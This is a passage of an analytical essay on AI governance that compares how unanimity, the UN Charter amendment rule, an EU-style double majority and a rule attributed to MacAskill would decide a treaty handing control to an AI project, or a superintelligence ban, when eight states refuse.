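Suppose 190 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties back the handover treaty and eight refuse, among them a leading AI power and a very populous state. The result depends on the voting rule and on which countries these are, so some assumptions are necessary:

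- The populous state is India, with 18 per cent of the world's people. The AI power is either the United States, with 4 per cent, or China, with 17 per cent. The other six are small and have 1 per cent between them.
- All eight are UN members. Under the Charter rule, supporters propose the handover as an amendment, and 185 of the 193 members ratify it.
- The double majority is the one that the Council of the European Union uses for most decisions, 55 per cent of states with 65 per cent of the population.
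- Under MacAskill's rule, the handover counts as a major decision, votes match the equity in the plan, and none of the small states is a founder.

For comparison, the last column supposes that the eight are all small and have 1 per cent of the world's people in total.

| Rule | The United States, India and six small states refuse | China, India and six small states refuse | Eight small states refuse |
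|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| UN Charter | Fails, by the American veto | Fails, by the Chinese veto | Passes |
| Double majority | Passes, with 77% of the population | Fails, with 64% | Passes, with 99% |
| MacAskill's rule | Fails, with at most 48% of the votes | Passes, with at least 67% | Passes, with at least 67% |

Only unanimity protects the eight small states. Under the Charter rule, they would need 57 other states to refuse too in order to block a decision, and under MacAskill's rule the nine founders could decide without them. That decision would not legally bind countries outside the project, but it would let the project put its own AI in charge, so the practical effect on those countries might be nearly the same.

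If the United States and India refuse, the double majority would still bind them, along with about 1.9 billion people in the eight countries. Helfer's compliance deficit would be most serious here, because the American government would not want to obey and might have an AI as capable as the one the others had appointed. If China refuses instead of the United States, the treaty fails by only one percentage point of the world's population.

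If the same states voted the same way on a ban on building superintelligence, the results in the table would not change. The United States could block the ban under the Charter rule and MacAskill's rule even though 190 states wanted it. Only the double majority would make the ban binding on American companies.
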